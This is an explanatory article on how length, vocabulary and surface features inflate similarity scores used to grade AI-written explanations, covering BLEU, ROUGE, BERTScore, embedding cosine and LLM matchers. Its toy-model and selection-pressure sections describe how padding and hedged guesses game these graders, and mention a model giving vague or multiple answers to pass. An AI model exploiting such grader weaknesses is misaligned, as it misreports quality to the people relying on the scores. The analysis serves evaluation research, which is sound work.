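# How length and vocabulary inflate similarity scores for AI-written explanations

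## How an explanation is scored against a reference answer

Researchers who build and study language models often need to grade thousands of explanations at a time. A model may have explained a natural phenomenon, a flaw in an essay, or what one component of another network does. A common way to grade explanations automatically is to write an ideal answer in advance, called the reference answer, and compute a similarity score that measures how close each explanation comes to it. Benchmarks average these scores to rank models, and some training methods use them as the reward that the model learns to increase. In both cases, it matters whether a text can score higher by being longer or using more different words without explaining anything more.

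Suppose the question is why the Earth has seasons, and the reference answer is: "The Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year and gets steeper light and longer days." We have three explanations to score against it.

- The slant answer: "Our planet spins at a slant, so the north gets more sunshine in June and the south in December."
- The rambling answer: "Seasons are a fascinating topic with many sides. The weather depends on the oceans, the winds, the clouds and the height of the land. The Earth's axis is tilted and this matters. The Sun is a star, the Moon causes tides, and for half the year the days get longer."
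- The orbit answer: "The Earth's orbit is oval, so each hemisphere moves towards the Sun for half the year and gets stronger light and longer days."

Anyone who knows the subject would pass the slant answer, give the rambling answer some credit, and fail the orbit answer, which is fluent but wrong (the Earth is nearest to the Sun in early January). But grading by hand is slow. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), people graded model answers to exam questions with the reference answer in front of them and still spent more than a minute per answer on average. Grading a large number of answers therefore requires a program, and there are four main families of program.

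### Counting shared words

The oldest scorers count single words or short runs of words, called n-grams, where n is the number of words. Precision (P) is the share of the explanation's n-grams that occur in the reference answer. Recall (R) is the share of the reference answer's n-grams that occur in the explanation. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which stays close to the lower of the two.

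BLEU, a score made for machine translation, is based on precision. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) describes a program that computes precision over a whole test set for runs of one, two, three and four words (n-grams), then takes the geometric mean of the four figures. One of its two corrections for length clips the count of each n-gram, so that the n-gram earns credit no more often than it occurs in a reference. Papineni and colleagues present clipping as a guard against "cheating" by repetition. The rambling answer, for example, contains "the" eleven times, while the reference answer contains it three times. Clipping reduces the rambling answer's matches from 25 of its 50 words to 15.

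The other correction is a brevity penalty. The easiest way to maximise precision alone is to output a single word that is likely to appear in the reference, so BLEU multiplies the score by e^(1 − r/c) whenever the candidate's length c is less than the reference length r. Overlong texts get no separate penalty because surplus words already lower precision. Papineni and colleagues gave an early description of the problem in this report when they explained why BLEU does not simply use recall. BLEU allows several reference translations, each with its own choice of words, and a system that tried to recall all the choices would produce a bad translation.

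ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, was originally based on recall, the share of the reference answer that also appears in the explanation. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count single words and word pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Many papers now report the F1 version under the same name. The difference matters for length because recall, unlike F1, doesn't penalize an explanation for text that isn't in the reference answer.

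Here are the single-word scores for the three explanations, with clipping.

| Explanation | Words | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slant answer (right) | 19 | 5 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Rambling answer (partly right) | 50 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Orbit answer (wrong) | 23 | 19 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

An expert would rank the answers in the opposite order. Counting word pairs makes the mismatch worse, because the orbit answer shares 14 of the reference answer's 22 pairs and the slant answer shares none. The slant answer's BLEU score is therefore zero unless the program smooths the counts.

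The weakness is real, although the example is deliberately exaggerated. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives a case in which BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars" when the reference is "people like foreign cars". Good human texts also overlap little with each other. *References Matter* (2025) reports an experiment on three collections in which several people had summarised the same document. Human summaries averaged between 25 and 29 points out of 100 on ROUGE-L when scored against the other people's summaries.

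Even so, word counting remains the default in summarisation. *References Matter* surveys summarisation papers from three computational linguistics conferences (ACL, EMNLP and INLG) in 2023 and 2024. ROUGE appears in 79% of them and BERTScore, explained next, in 44%. Some of the papers include no experiments, so the shares among those that do are slightly higher.

### Pairing word pieces by meaning

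To give credit for "imported" where the reference answer has "foreign", a program needs to measure how close two words are in meaning. It can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts, or parts of texts, so that items with related meanings lie close together. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

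BERTScore applies this to word pieces, the words or fragments of words into which a language model splits its input. The name comes from BERT, a language model whose embedding for a piece depends on the sentence around it, so that "light" in "light rain" and "light" in "sunlight" need not get the same numbers. The program computes an embedding for every piece of the reference answer and every piece of the explanation, scales them all to length 1, and takes the cosine of every cross pair. Then each piece picks its best partner in the other text. With x for the pieces of the reference answer, y for those of the explanation, and |x| and |y| for how many there are:

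Recall = (1/|x|) · Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

Precision = (1/|y|) · Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

F1 = 2 · Precision · Recall / (Precision + Recall)

In a small example with invented cosines, the reference is "tilted axis" and the explanation is "slanted spin today". The cosine is 0.9 for "tilted" and "slanted", 0.7 for "axis" and "spin", and 0.3 for every other pair. Recall is (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.80. Precision is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.3)/3 = 0.63, lower because the best match for "today" is only 0.3. F1 is 0.71. An optional weighting gives more weight to word pieces that appear in fewer of the test set's reference sentences.

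Recall takes a maximum over the pieces of the explanation, and adding pieces cannot lower a maximum. Additional text can therefore only raise recall or leave it unchanged, apart from the small shifts that new context causes in the embeddings of the old pieces. The precision formula has no equivalent of BLEU's clipping, so any number of pieces in the explanation can pair with the same piece of the reference answer. Repeating a well-matched phrase therefore does little to lower the score.

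Zhang and colleagues observed that BERTScore values occupy a narrow part of the possible range, which they tentatively attribute to the geometry of the embeddings. They estimated a floor b by scoring a million pairs of random, unrelated sentences, and offer a rescaled score, (score − b)/(1 − b), which is easier to read and doesn't change any ranking. In *References Matter*, four language models on three datasets all get BERTScores between 89.7 and 91.3, while their ROUGE-1 scores run from 35.9 to 47.7. With a high floor, adding an irrelevant word lowers the score less. If "today" in the tiny example had a cosine of 0.6 with its nearest partner instead of 0.3, adding it would lower F1 only from 0.80 to 0.77.

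Researchers have recently begun using BERTScore to train models as well as evaluate them. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the BERTScore F1 between a model's output and a reference line of dialogue as one part of the reward.

### One embedding for the whole text

A simpler method gives each text a single embedding and takes the cosine between the two. The model still computes an embedding for each piece of the text, then merges them into one list of numbers of fixed size, often by averaging. This last step is called pooling. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that the size of the pooled embedding does not depend on the length of the document. The cosine also ignores the magnitudes of the two vectors. Even so, the toy model below suggests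 that the length of a text can still affect its score.

A single cosine score is also harder to interpret than a score based on matching words or word pieces, where one can see which pairs matched. According to Opitz and colleagues, it may reflect sameness of meaning, relatedness, paraphrase, relevance, or superficial traits such as shared words. The score mixes these, and no one can tell from it how much each contributes.

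Whole-text cosine is also used as a training signal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model on Tibetan translation and headlines in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*. The model samples eight outputs for every prompt, and each output's reward is based on the cosine between its embedding and a reference text's embedding. The reward is zero when the cosine is below a threshold, and cosines above the threshold are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Because the embedding model covers several languages, an output that mixed languages could still score well, so they added a separate rule that checks each output's script.

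### A language model that checks for agreement

A matcher is a language model that gets the question, the reference answer and the response, and decides whether the response agrees with the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues distinguish this from the more familiar arrangement in which a language model judges a response with no reference answer to hand. Such a judge must work out whether the response belongs to the set of all correct answers, which takes knowledge of the subject. The matcher needs only to work out whether two texts are equivalent in the context of the question, and for most questions that is easier. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where a rule-based checker supplies the truth, the model DeepSeek-V3 reached an agreement of 0.98 as a matcher and 0.72 as a judge. (The measure is Scott's π, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.)

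A matcher ought to accept the slant answer and reject the orbit answer, which none of the word counts managed. The rambling answer is harder to judge with a plain yes or no, because it names the tilt but never uses it to explain anything. Chandak and colleagues tested on questions with one correct answer, and had to discard more than half of the questions from two existing multiple-choice benchmarks to get them. They say simple matching does not suit tasks such as summarisation and translation. Explanations seem closer to those tasks than to exam questions, since good explanations can word the same points in many ways or make different points.

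### Surface features and length bias

A surface feature is a property of a text, such as length or word choice, that can change while the content stays the same. Lexical variety is closely related to both. It can be measured as the number of different words in a text or as the ratio of different words to total words, and the two measures can disagree. The slant answer has 17 different words among its 19, a ratio of 0.89, and the rambling answer has 36 among its 50, a ratio of 0.72. The rambling answer is more varied by the count but less varied by the ratio, because any long text has to reuse words like "the" and "and". A claim that "varied vocabulary raises the score" is therefore ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

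A grader has a length bias if it systematically gives higher scores to longer texts, or to shorter ones, when quality is equal. This bias is hard to detect because extra content can make an explanation both longer and better, and a grader that scores it higher for that content isn't biased. An experimenter therefore has to vary the length while holding the content fixed, or measure quality independently.

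A grader's length bias may do little harm while all the texts have roughly the same length and nobody writes for the score. The harm grows when some process selects texts by their scores, such as a training run, a developer who tries prompts until the benchmark number goes up, or a program that drafts twenty explanations and keeps the top one. Each of these will turn up easy ways to raise the score, if there are any. Raising a score by exploiting a grader's weakness is called gaming, and selection can produce it without anyone intending it.

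Chandak and colleagues found that matchers agree with human graders about as well as the graders agree with one another, but they state that they did not study gaming or optimisation pressure. They mention the example of a model that gives a vague answer, or several answers at once, to improve its chances of passing. High agreement on ordinary answers shows that a grader has little bias on them. It doesn't establish the same for texts selected for their scores, because those texts are no longer a random sample of ordinary answers.

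### A toy model of points and guesses

We can calculate how much length raises a score in a simple case. The toy model below illustrates how the formulas behave, and its numbers don't come from any experiment.

Suppose the reference answer makes n separate points. We model each point as a vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others, and the embedding of the reference answer as their sum. The explanation makes L different points, k of which are also in the reference answer. The other L − k are perpendicular to every point in the reference answer. Precision is k/L and recall is k/n.

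For the cosine, multiply the two sums out. Each matching pair contributes 1 and every other pair contributes 0, so the dot product is k. By Pythagoras the reference answer's vector has length √n and the explanation's has length √L. Hence

cosine = k/√(nL) = √(k/L · k/n),

which is the geometric mean of precision and recall. F1, their harmonic mean, comes to 2k/(n + L). A harmonic mean never exceeds the geometric mean of the same two numbers, so in this model the cosine is always at least as generous as F1, and the gap is widest when precision and recall are far apart. With a reference answer of four points:

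| Explanation | L | k | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct point | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Two correct points | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Four correct, four irrelevant | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Four correct, twelve irrelevant | 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

An explanation with two points that both match the reference gets the same cosine as one with eight points of which four match, though a reader might well prefer one to the other. Surplus points lower the cosine less than they lower precision, because the cosine divides by √L, where L is the number of points in the explanation, and precision divides by L. Recall does not divide by L, so surplus points do not lower it.

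Length alone does not affect the score here. If an explanation makes all its points twice, its vector doubles in length but keeps the same direction, so its cosine is unchanged. The score changes with the number of different points, which is closer to a measure of variety than of word count.

Now suppose the writer is unsure whether the reference answer contains a further point. Let p be the probability that it does and that the explanation has not already covered the point. Whether including the point raises the expected score depends on the scorer.

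Under recall, the expected score rises from k/n to (k + p)/n for any p above zero, so the best policy is to include everything.

If k of an explanation's L points match the reference answer, adding a guess that matches with probability p changes the expected precision from k/L to (k + p)/(L + 1). This is an increase exactly when p > k/L, meaning the guess is more likely to match than the average point already made.

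If an explanation shares k words with the reference answer and the two texts have n + L words in total, its F1 score is 2k/(n + L). Adding one word with probability p of matching another word in the reference changes the expected score to 2(k + p)/(n + L + 1). The expected score rises when p is greater than k/(n + L), which is half the current F1.

Under the cosine, the condition is (k + p)/√(L + 1) > k/√L, or p > k(√(1 + 1/L) − 1). For all but the shortest texts, √(1 + 1/L) − 1 is very close to 1/(2L), so p must exceed roughly k/(2L), which is half the current precision. The exact threshold is always slightly lower than k/(2L).

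| Score | Adding a guess pays when | Threshold with 2 correct points out of 2 | Threshold with 2 correct points out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | p > 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F1 | p > half the current F1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Cosine | p > roughly half the current precision | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Precision | p > the current precision | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The reference answer again makes four points. When an explanation already has two correct points, adding a guess with a 50% chance of being right raises the expected F1 from 0.67 to 0.71 and the expected cosine from 0.71 to 0.72, but lowers the expected precision from 1.00 to 0.83. The last column seems more worrying. Once an explanation is diffuse, further guesses can raise the expected score with a lower chance of being right, and under the cosine a point that is 85% likely to miss is still worth including.

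The F1 result resembles one in classifier theory. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) show that a program that knows the true probability of each label maximises F1 by attaching every label whose probability exceeds half of the best F1 it can achieve. If that best F1 is 0.6, the program should attach a label with a 31% chance of being right. They also show that a classifier with no information maximises F1 by attaching every label to every item, which they note can be undesirable. By analogy, a writer who has no idea which considerations the reference answer contains maximises F1 by listing all of them.

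Because of BLEU's brevity penalty, padding an explanation raises its score until it reaches the length of the reference answer, even if none of the padding matches. Consider a single-word version of BLEU, with points standing in for words. Two correct points against a four-point reference answer have a precision of 1, but the penalty e^(1 − 4/2) cuts the score to 0.37. Adding two irrelevant points halves the precision but removes the penalty, so the score rises to 0.50.

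### What the toy model leaves out

The toy model adds vectors, and their sum is the same in any order. It therefore gives identical scores to "the days are long because the Sun is high" and "the Sun is high because the days are long", although an explanation mainly has to get cause and effect the right way round. Real scorers are slightly more sensitive to order. Zhang and colleagues note that BLEU, which compares short runs of words, only mildly penalises exchanging "A because B" for "B because A", and they expect embeddings that depend on context to do better.

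The toy model also cannot represent negation. It can treat "distance from the Sun does not cause the seasons" as the same point as the claim it denies or as a different point, but not as the opposite point. A false statement lowers the score as much as a true and useful statement that the reference answer leaves out, so p in the thresholds above is the probability of agreeing with the reference answer, not of being right. The model gives the central cause no more weight than a side remark.

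The assumption that does the most work is that different points are perpendicular. Points about the same subject, in the same register of English, probably share a good deal of direction. To see what this does, let any two different points have a cosine of c. The formula becomes

cosine = [k + (nL − k)c] / √([n + n(n − 1)c] · [L + L(L − 1)c]),

which reduces to k/√(nL) when c is 0. Put c at 0.5, purely for illustration, and keep n = 4. One irrelevant point now scores 0.63. Four irrelevant points score 0.80 and eight score 0.84, with nothing correct in any of them, because the directions peculiar to each point average out and the shared direction remains. One correct point on its own scores 0.79, slightly less than the four irrelevant ones. So under correlated embeddings length can raise the cosine with no lucky guesses at all, and how far real embedding models behave like this is a question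 for measurement.

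## What embeddings register and what they miss

The toy model added up one vector per point. A real embedding model merges vectors by pooling, which affects long texts differently from short ones.

### From many vectors to one

Most embedding models are transformers, which are networks built from attention layers. For each word piece, an attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors derived from the pieces of the text. The weights are positive, add up to 1, and are larger for pieces that match it well. After the last layer, the model pools the vectors into one, either by averaging them all or by keeping only the vector of a special marker, which already contains a weighted average of the rest.

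Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, work out what averaging does to a text of k sentences. They treat each sentence as a vector of length 1 and the text as the average of its sentences. Let D be the mean cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between two different sentences of the text. The mean distance between a sentence and the whole text is then

1 − √(1 − D(k − 1)/k).

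The more a text's sentences differ from one another, the further the text's embedding lies from each of them. The formula behind this treats the text's embedding as the average of its sentences' embeddings, which is only an approximation of how real models work. To check it, Gao and colleagues joined sentences from scientific abstracts into 600 texts of ten sentences each, and encoded each text whole with the embedding model bge-large. The distance between the sentences and the distance from the text to its sentences still rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

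The same algebra shows how length affects a comparison with a reference answer. Suppose the reference answer is one sentence and any two different sentences have a cosine of 0.5, the illustrative value used with the toy model. One explanation contains the reference sentence among others, and another contains only other sentences.

| Sentences in the explanation | Cosine if it includes the reference sentence | Cosine if it does not |
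|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Very many | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Extra sentences lower the score of the good explanation and raise the score of the irrelevant one, until the two scores no longer differ. The effect of length on cosine similarity therefore varies even within one model, depending on what the text already contains and how much the reference answer covers.

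Search engines are close to the first column because they compare a short query with long documents. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments on Dragon+ and Contriever, two models that rank documents by their embeddings, and found a bias toward shorter documents. Dilution of this kind would produce such a bias, though it may not be the only cause.

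### Length-induced embedding collapse

In *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) named the tendency of long texts to get embeddings that differ little from one another. They trace it to attention, which repeatedly averages information across the pieces of a text before pooling. Each round of averaging acts as a low-pass filter, removing some of what distinguishes the pieces and keeping what they share. They propose that this filter gets stronger as the text gets longer.

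A small calculation with invented numbers shows how attention could spread out in longer texts. Attention turns match scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose one piece of text has a score of 2 and all the others have 0. In a text of 10 pieces, the matching piece gets 45% of the weight. In a text of 100 pieces, it gets 7%, and the result is close to a plain average. TempScale, a proposed correction that needs no retraining, divides every score by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 would raise the matching piece's weight in the longer text to 36%.

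Gao and colleagues accept that the embeddings of long texts bunch together but dispute that length is the main reason. They lengthened each sentence in a corpus by repeating it, adding the sentences that follow it, or adding random sentences from the same corpus. Then they measured the average distance between the resulting embeddings. On scientific abstracts with bge-large, repeating every sentence ten times reduced the distance only slightly. Adding consecutive sentences reduced it faster, and adding random sentences to make ten-sentence texts reduced it roughly three times as much as repetition did. The pattern was similar for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

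The repetition test comes closest to varying length alone. Under plain averaging, repetition would change nothing, since the average of ten copies is the original. The small drop must therefore come from somewhere else in the network, possibly from the attention effect. The two accounts can both be right, with the mixing of different content as the larger factor.

The theory in the same paper supports this less strongly than the experiment does. Gao and colleagues prove that averaging each vector with randomly chosen others always reduces the mean distance in a collection. But for distances based on the dot product, their formula limits the reduction to about 1/n for n vectors, or a thousandth for a thousand vectors. Any large drop has to come from cosine's division by the lengths of the averaged vectors, which are shorter when the vectors being averaged point in different directions. The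 paper gives only a brief argument for that case.

Bunching does not always change search results. Gao and colleagues searched each altered corpus with 1,000 of the original sentences. Repetition almost never changed the nearest neighbour. When consecutive or random sentences were added, the nearest neighbour stayed the same in only about 70% of cases, and less often as the texts grew.

None of these experiments scored explanations against a fixed reference answer, so they do not measure how much padding would raise a score. They do show that a raw cosine means little unless the reader knows which embedding model produced it. The average distance between two sentences of the same corpus settled near 0.8 for all-mpnet, 0.6 for bge-large and 0.2 for e5-large, which corresponds to average cosines of about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. A cosine of 0.8 with the reference answer would therefore be far above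 average under all-mpnet but typical of two arbitrary sentences under e5-large. A training reward that begins at a fixed cosine threshold, like the one in the Tibetan experiment, needs a new threshold for each embedding model.

### Negation and other small changes of meaning

Embedding similarity often penalizes wrong statements only slightly, which makes padding matter more. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) tests the embedding model GTE-large-en-v1.5 on a reference answer, its negation, and a language model's response. Only the response's conclusion was closer to the reference answer than the negation was. This is a single example, and the conclusion was correctly ranked first, but a response that stated the exact opposite of the reference answer would also have scored well.

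*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have a high cosine similarity even though they contradict each other. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embedding models failed a simple negation test, in which one sentence should have been much closer to a second than to a third.

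The word "not" changes an embedding in a fairly consistent way. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines models that embed images and captions in one space, and subtracts the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for many concepts. The differences are 31% as long as a full embedding and point in similar directions across concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62. The paper therefore attributes the failure to how embeddings are compared, since they do contain the information. Geometry suggests why the comparison fails. If two vectors of length 1 differ by a vector of length 0.31, their cosine is 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95. Adding "not" therefore lowers the score by only about 0.05, and a correct paraphrase in different words could easily lower it more.

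*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tests embedding models on negation and three other changes in meaning. A program converts an English sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, changes one thing in the graph, and generates a new English sentence from it. The change is a negation, a swap of roles (the doer becomes the one acted on), an antonym, or a broader term such as "bird" for "penguin". A model passes if it places a translation of the original sentence closer to the original than to the altered version. Guessing would pass half the time. The tests cover more than 275 languages and a range of models with fewer than 600 million parameters.

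No model passed every time. Negation was the easiest change to detect on all three datasets, and the other three changes were harder, in no consistent order. This is compatible with the high cosines for negated sentences, because a model passes if the original scores higher by any margin. A grader needs a larger margin, because differences in wording can raise or lower the score enough to hide a small penalty for a false statement. Of the four changes, role swaps matter most for explanations because they can reverse cause and effect.

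Models detected the changes less accurately in longer texts. On one dataset, their average accuracy was 9.4% lower on texts of a few sentences than on single sentences, and 15.4% lower on paragraphs. On another, it was 16.0% lower on paragraphs than on single sentences. Only one sentence was altered in each text, so the unchanged sentences diluted the difference, as expected if embeddings average over the text. The test may slightly overstate the models' accuracy, because the program regenerates the altered sentence from a graph, which can change its wording as well as its meaning and so make the change easier to detect.

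Embeddings also capture differences in number poorly. In an example from Opitz and colleagues, "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" have a similarity of 0.76. The model in that example splits its embedding into parts trained to reflect separate aspects of meaning, and these parts show that the shared concepts raise the score while the different quantities lower it.

### Altered references in translation

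*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for translation scorers, measures such errors for BERTScore, which does no pooling. It keeps a machine translation fixed and alters the human reference that a scorer compares it with. It covers translation from English into German, Chinese and Korean, with seven kinds of alteration and 705 passages per language (fewer for swapped names, because some passages contain no names). A sound scorer should give the translation a higher score against the clean reference than against the altered one. In a check with native speakers, the clean reference won 99.8% of comparisons and the rest were ties.

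| Alteration to the reference | Average fall in BERTScore | Altered reference scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments left in English | 0.100 | 0% |
| Scrambled or missing letters | 0.094 | 0% |
| Replaced by a neighbouring passage | 0.066 | 4% |
| Replaced by a translation into a third language | 0.060 | 0% |
| Neighbouring passage added at the end | 0.023 | 0% |
| Main statement negated | 0.011 | 5% |
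| Names swapped for other names | −0.037 (a rise) | 95% |

Spelling evidently affects BERTScore more than whether a sentence affirms or denies its claim. Negating the main statement nearly always lowered the score, but only about a ninth as much as scrambling letters did. Replacing the whole reference with a different passage also lowered the score less than scrambling the reference's letters. The scrambling was heavy, affecting 30% to 90% of the text, but even the mildest level lowered the score by 0.068.

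The study altered the references, but its results should also apply to altered answers, because BERTScore's F1 stays the same when the two texts are swapped, apart from the optional word weighting. An explanation that reverses the main claim of its reference answer should therefore lose a similarly small amount. The added passages made the references 62% to 113% longer, depending on the language, and an explanation with that much surplus text would likewise lose only about 0.02.

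The result for names is the most striking but the least secure. Kim and colleagues conclude that BERTScore rewards the error. But in the example they print, the German reference with the swapped name is shorter than the clean one and worded differently throughout. Scores also rose by 43 points out of 100 on chrF, which measures shared runs of characters, and replacing a few names cannot by itself create that much overlap with a fixed translation. The rise was smallest in the passages with the most names to swap (0.027 for BERTScore, against 0.043 in those with the fewest), where a reward for wrong names should have been largest. It seems more likely that the altered references happened to be worded more like the machine translations. The finding that negation lowers scores only slightly is better evidence because it doesn't depend on this comparison.

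Kim and colleagues also tested XCOMET and MetricX, networks trained to predict human judgments of translation errors using the source sentence as well as the reference. Their scores, too, fell far more for scrambled letters than for a negation, about 4.5 times as much for XCOMET and 7 times as much for MetricX. Training on human judgments evidently helps, but not enough to make a negation lower the score more than scrambled letters do.

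Rankings changed less than individual scores. When Kim and colleagues ranked nine translation systems using altered references, five of the seven alterations, including negation, changed the order of at most two of the 36 system pairs. A faulty reference lowers every system's score, so much of the effect cancels when the systems are compared. An error in one system's own answers affects only that system's score, so it does not cancel.

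### Length bias can run in either direction

Longer texts do not always score higher. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, studied quality estimators, which grade a translation from the source text without any reference. Some are learned scorers and others are language models prompted to list errors, so the findings do not concern embedding similarity. Their definition of length bias applies to any grader, however. For texts of length l,

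Bias(l) = E[score at length l] − θ,

where E is the average over texts of that length and θ is their true quality as judged by people. A positive value means that the grader overrates texts of that length, and a negative value means that it underrates them. A grader that is equally generous at every length has no preference for long or short texts, so the change in bias from one length to another is what matters. If the texts have equal quality, θ cancels from that difference. This makes the definition usable for a cosine, which has no common scale with human ratings.

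In the first of two tests of length, Zhang, Xu and colleagues took professionally revised translations in ten languages and lengthened each passage from one segment (a sentence or two) to five, extending the source text to match. They treat the revised translations as free of errors, so the scores should have stayed level, but scores from all six estimators fell in every language.

The second experiment kept the source the same and varied only the wordiness of the translation. A language model wrote several versions of each translation, and two professional annotators per language judged selected pairs without being told which version was meant to be shorter. The estimators then scored the 1,759 pairs that both annotators rated equal in quality. An unbiased estimator would score the shorter version higher half the time.

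| Estimator | Points lost from one segment to five (out of 100) | Shorter version preferred, from English / into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE (learned) | 4.0 to 8.0 | 56.4% / 51.9% |
| CometKiwi (learned) | 1.5 to 5.6 | 50.4% / 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (prompted) | 2.5 to 9.3 | 50.5% / 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B (prompted) | 5.4 to 13.5 | 49.9% / 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 (prompted; Pro in the first test, Flash in the second) | 1.8 to 8.6 | 40.6% / 42.2% |

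Qwen3-8B had the largest penalty in the first test and almost no preference in the second. A grader's response to length can therefore depend on whether the extra words add correct content or repeat what the text already says. The second test is the closer match for explanations padded without new content. In that test, the learned estimators leaned towards the shorter version, two prompted models were close to neutral, and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned clearly towards the longer one.

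The first test assumes that the translations are perfect, which is a weakness. Kim and colleagues, who used revised translations from the same collection, describe them as high-quality but not error-free, and a longer passage has more room for small flaws. One minor error lowers the score by 4 points on this scale, so real flaws could account for some of the smaller drops, but they are a poor explanation for a loss of 13.5 points.

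An earlier study suggests the opposite. In *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023) examined scorers such as BARTScore and GPTScore, which grade a summary by the probability a language model assigns to its words. They report that some of these scorers give longer summaries higher scores. Summary length varied with the model that wrote the summary, so this evidence is weaker than a comparison of matched versions.

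Zhang, Xu and colleagues traced MetricX's penalty on longer passages to its training data, which contained few long translations without errors, so the network had learned to associate length with mistakes. Larger versions did not reliably do better, but normalising for length during training made the predicted errors largely independent of text length. Giving the estimators a reference translation also reduced the penalty but did not remove it.

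## How far similarity scores agree with human judges

A scorer can miss negations and still be useful if it usually gives higher scores to the explanations that people prefer. The direct way to check this is to have people rate many explanations and compare their ratings with the scores.

### Explanations of answers about images

*e-ViL* (Kayser and colleagues, 2021) was a large early check of this kind, now mainly of historical interest because its models were small by current standards. Four models answered questions about images and explained each answer. Kayser and colleagues sampled 300 explanations of correct answers per model from each of three datasets and asked three crowdworkers whether each explanation justified the answer. A "yes" counted as 1, a "weak yes" as 2/3, a "weak no" as 1/3 and a "no" as 0. They excluded 34 explanations because all three raters had got the question itself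 wrong, which left 3,566.

They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between the average rating and each of ten automatic scores. The correlation is 1 if the explanations are in the same order by rating and by score, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The table shows six of the ten scores. METEOR counts shared words but also accepts synonyms and shared word stems, CIDEr gives more weight to distinctive phrases, and BLEURT is a version of BERT trained further on human ratings.

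| Score | All three datasets | Simple image questions (VQA-X) | Does the image support a sentence? (e-SNLI-VE) | Film scenes (VCR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |
| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| BLEURT | 0.248 | 0.338 | 0.208 | 0.128 |
| CIDEr | 0.245 | 0.404 | 0.133 | 0.093 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.238 | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 |
| BLEU (up to four words) | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |

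The best overall correlation between similarity scores and human ratings, 0.293, is low. If both follow bell curves, a scorer with that correlation picks the better-rated of two random explanations about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If a program drafts twenty explanations and keeps the one with the highest score, then on the same assumption that explanation is about 0.57 standard deviations better than average, compared with 1.87 for a perfect scorer. It will also have more of anything else that raises the score. If length had a correlation of 0.5 with the score and none with quality, the chosen explanation would be 0.93 standard deviations longer than average, so selecting by score would change length more than quality.

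Part of the shortfall comes from noise in the ratings, since the raters answered one broad question without a detailed rubric. But even if noise made up half the variance in the ratings, removing it would raise the correlation only to about 0.41.

The datasets probably differ because some questions allow more good explanations than others, as Kayser and colleagues suggest. In VQA-X there is often only one obvious thing to say. If the answer is "surfing", the explanation will be that a woman is riding a wave on a surfboard, which one can guess without seeing the picture. One VCR question is what would happen if one character gave another a bottle of wine. The reference explanation is that the second character is sad and that sad people drink too much, but a rater could accept several others. The pooled figure does not show how much agreement varies between datasets, and it may partly reflect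 other differences between them, because raters also gave VQA-X explanations the highest marks.

On VCR, the reported correlations with human judgments are not significant for BLEU, ROUGE or CIDEr. The threshold appears to be p < 0.001, which requires a correlation of about 0.095 with some 1,200 explanations, so CIDEr only just misses it. BLEU and ROUGE-L would also miss the usual 5% level, which requires about 0.06. When the reference gives one of many possible reasons, a good explanation that gives another reason may share little with it except common words and the people and objects named in the question, which bad explanations also share.

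### Long answers to open questions

Paragraph-length answers leave even more room for variation. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, examined ROUGE-L on ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". On the validation questions, answers that repeated the question five times scored 20.0, while RAG and BART + DPR, two systems that look up documents before answering, scored 16.1 and 18.5. On the test questions, the repeated questions still beat RAG.

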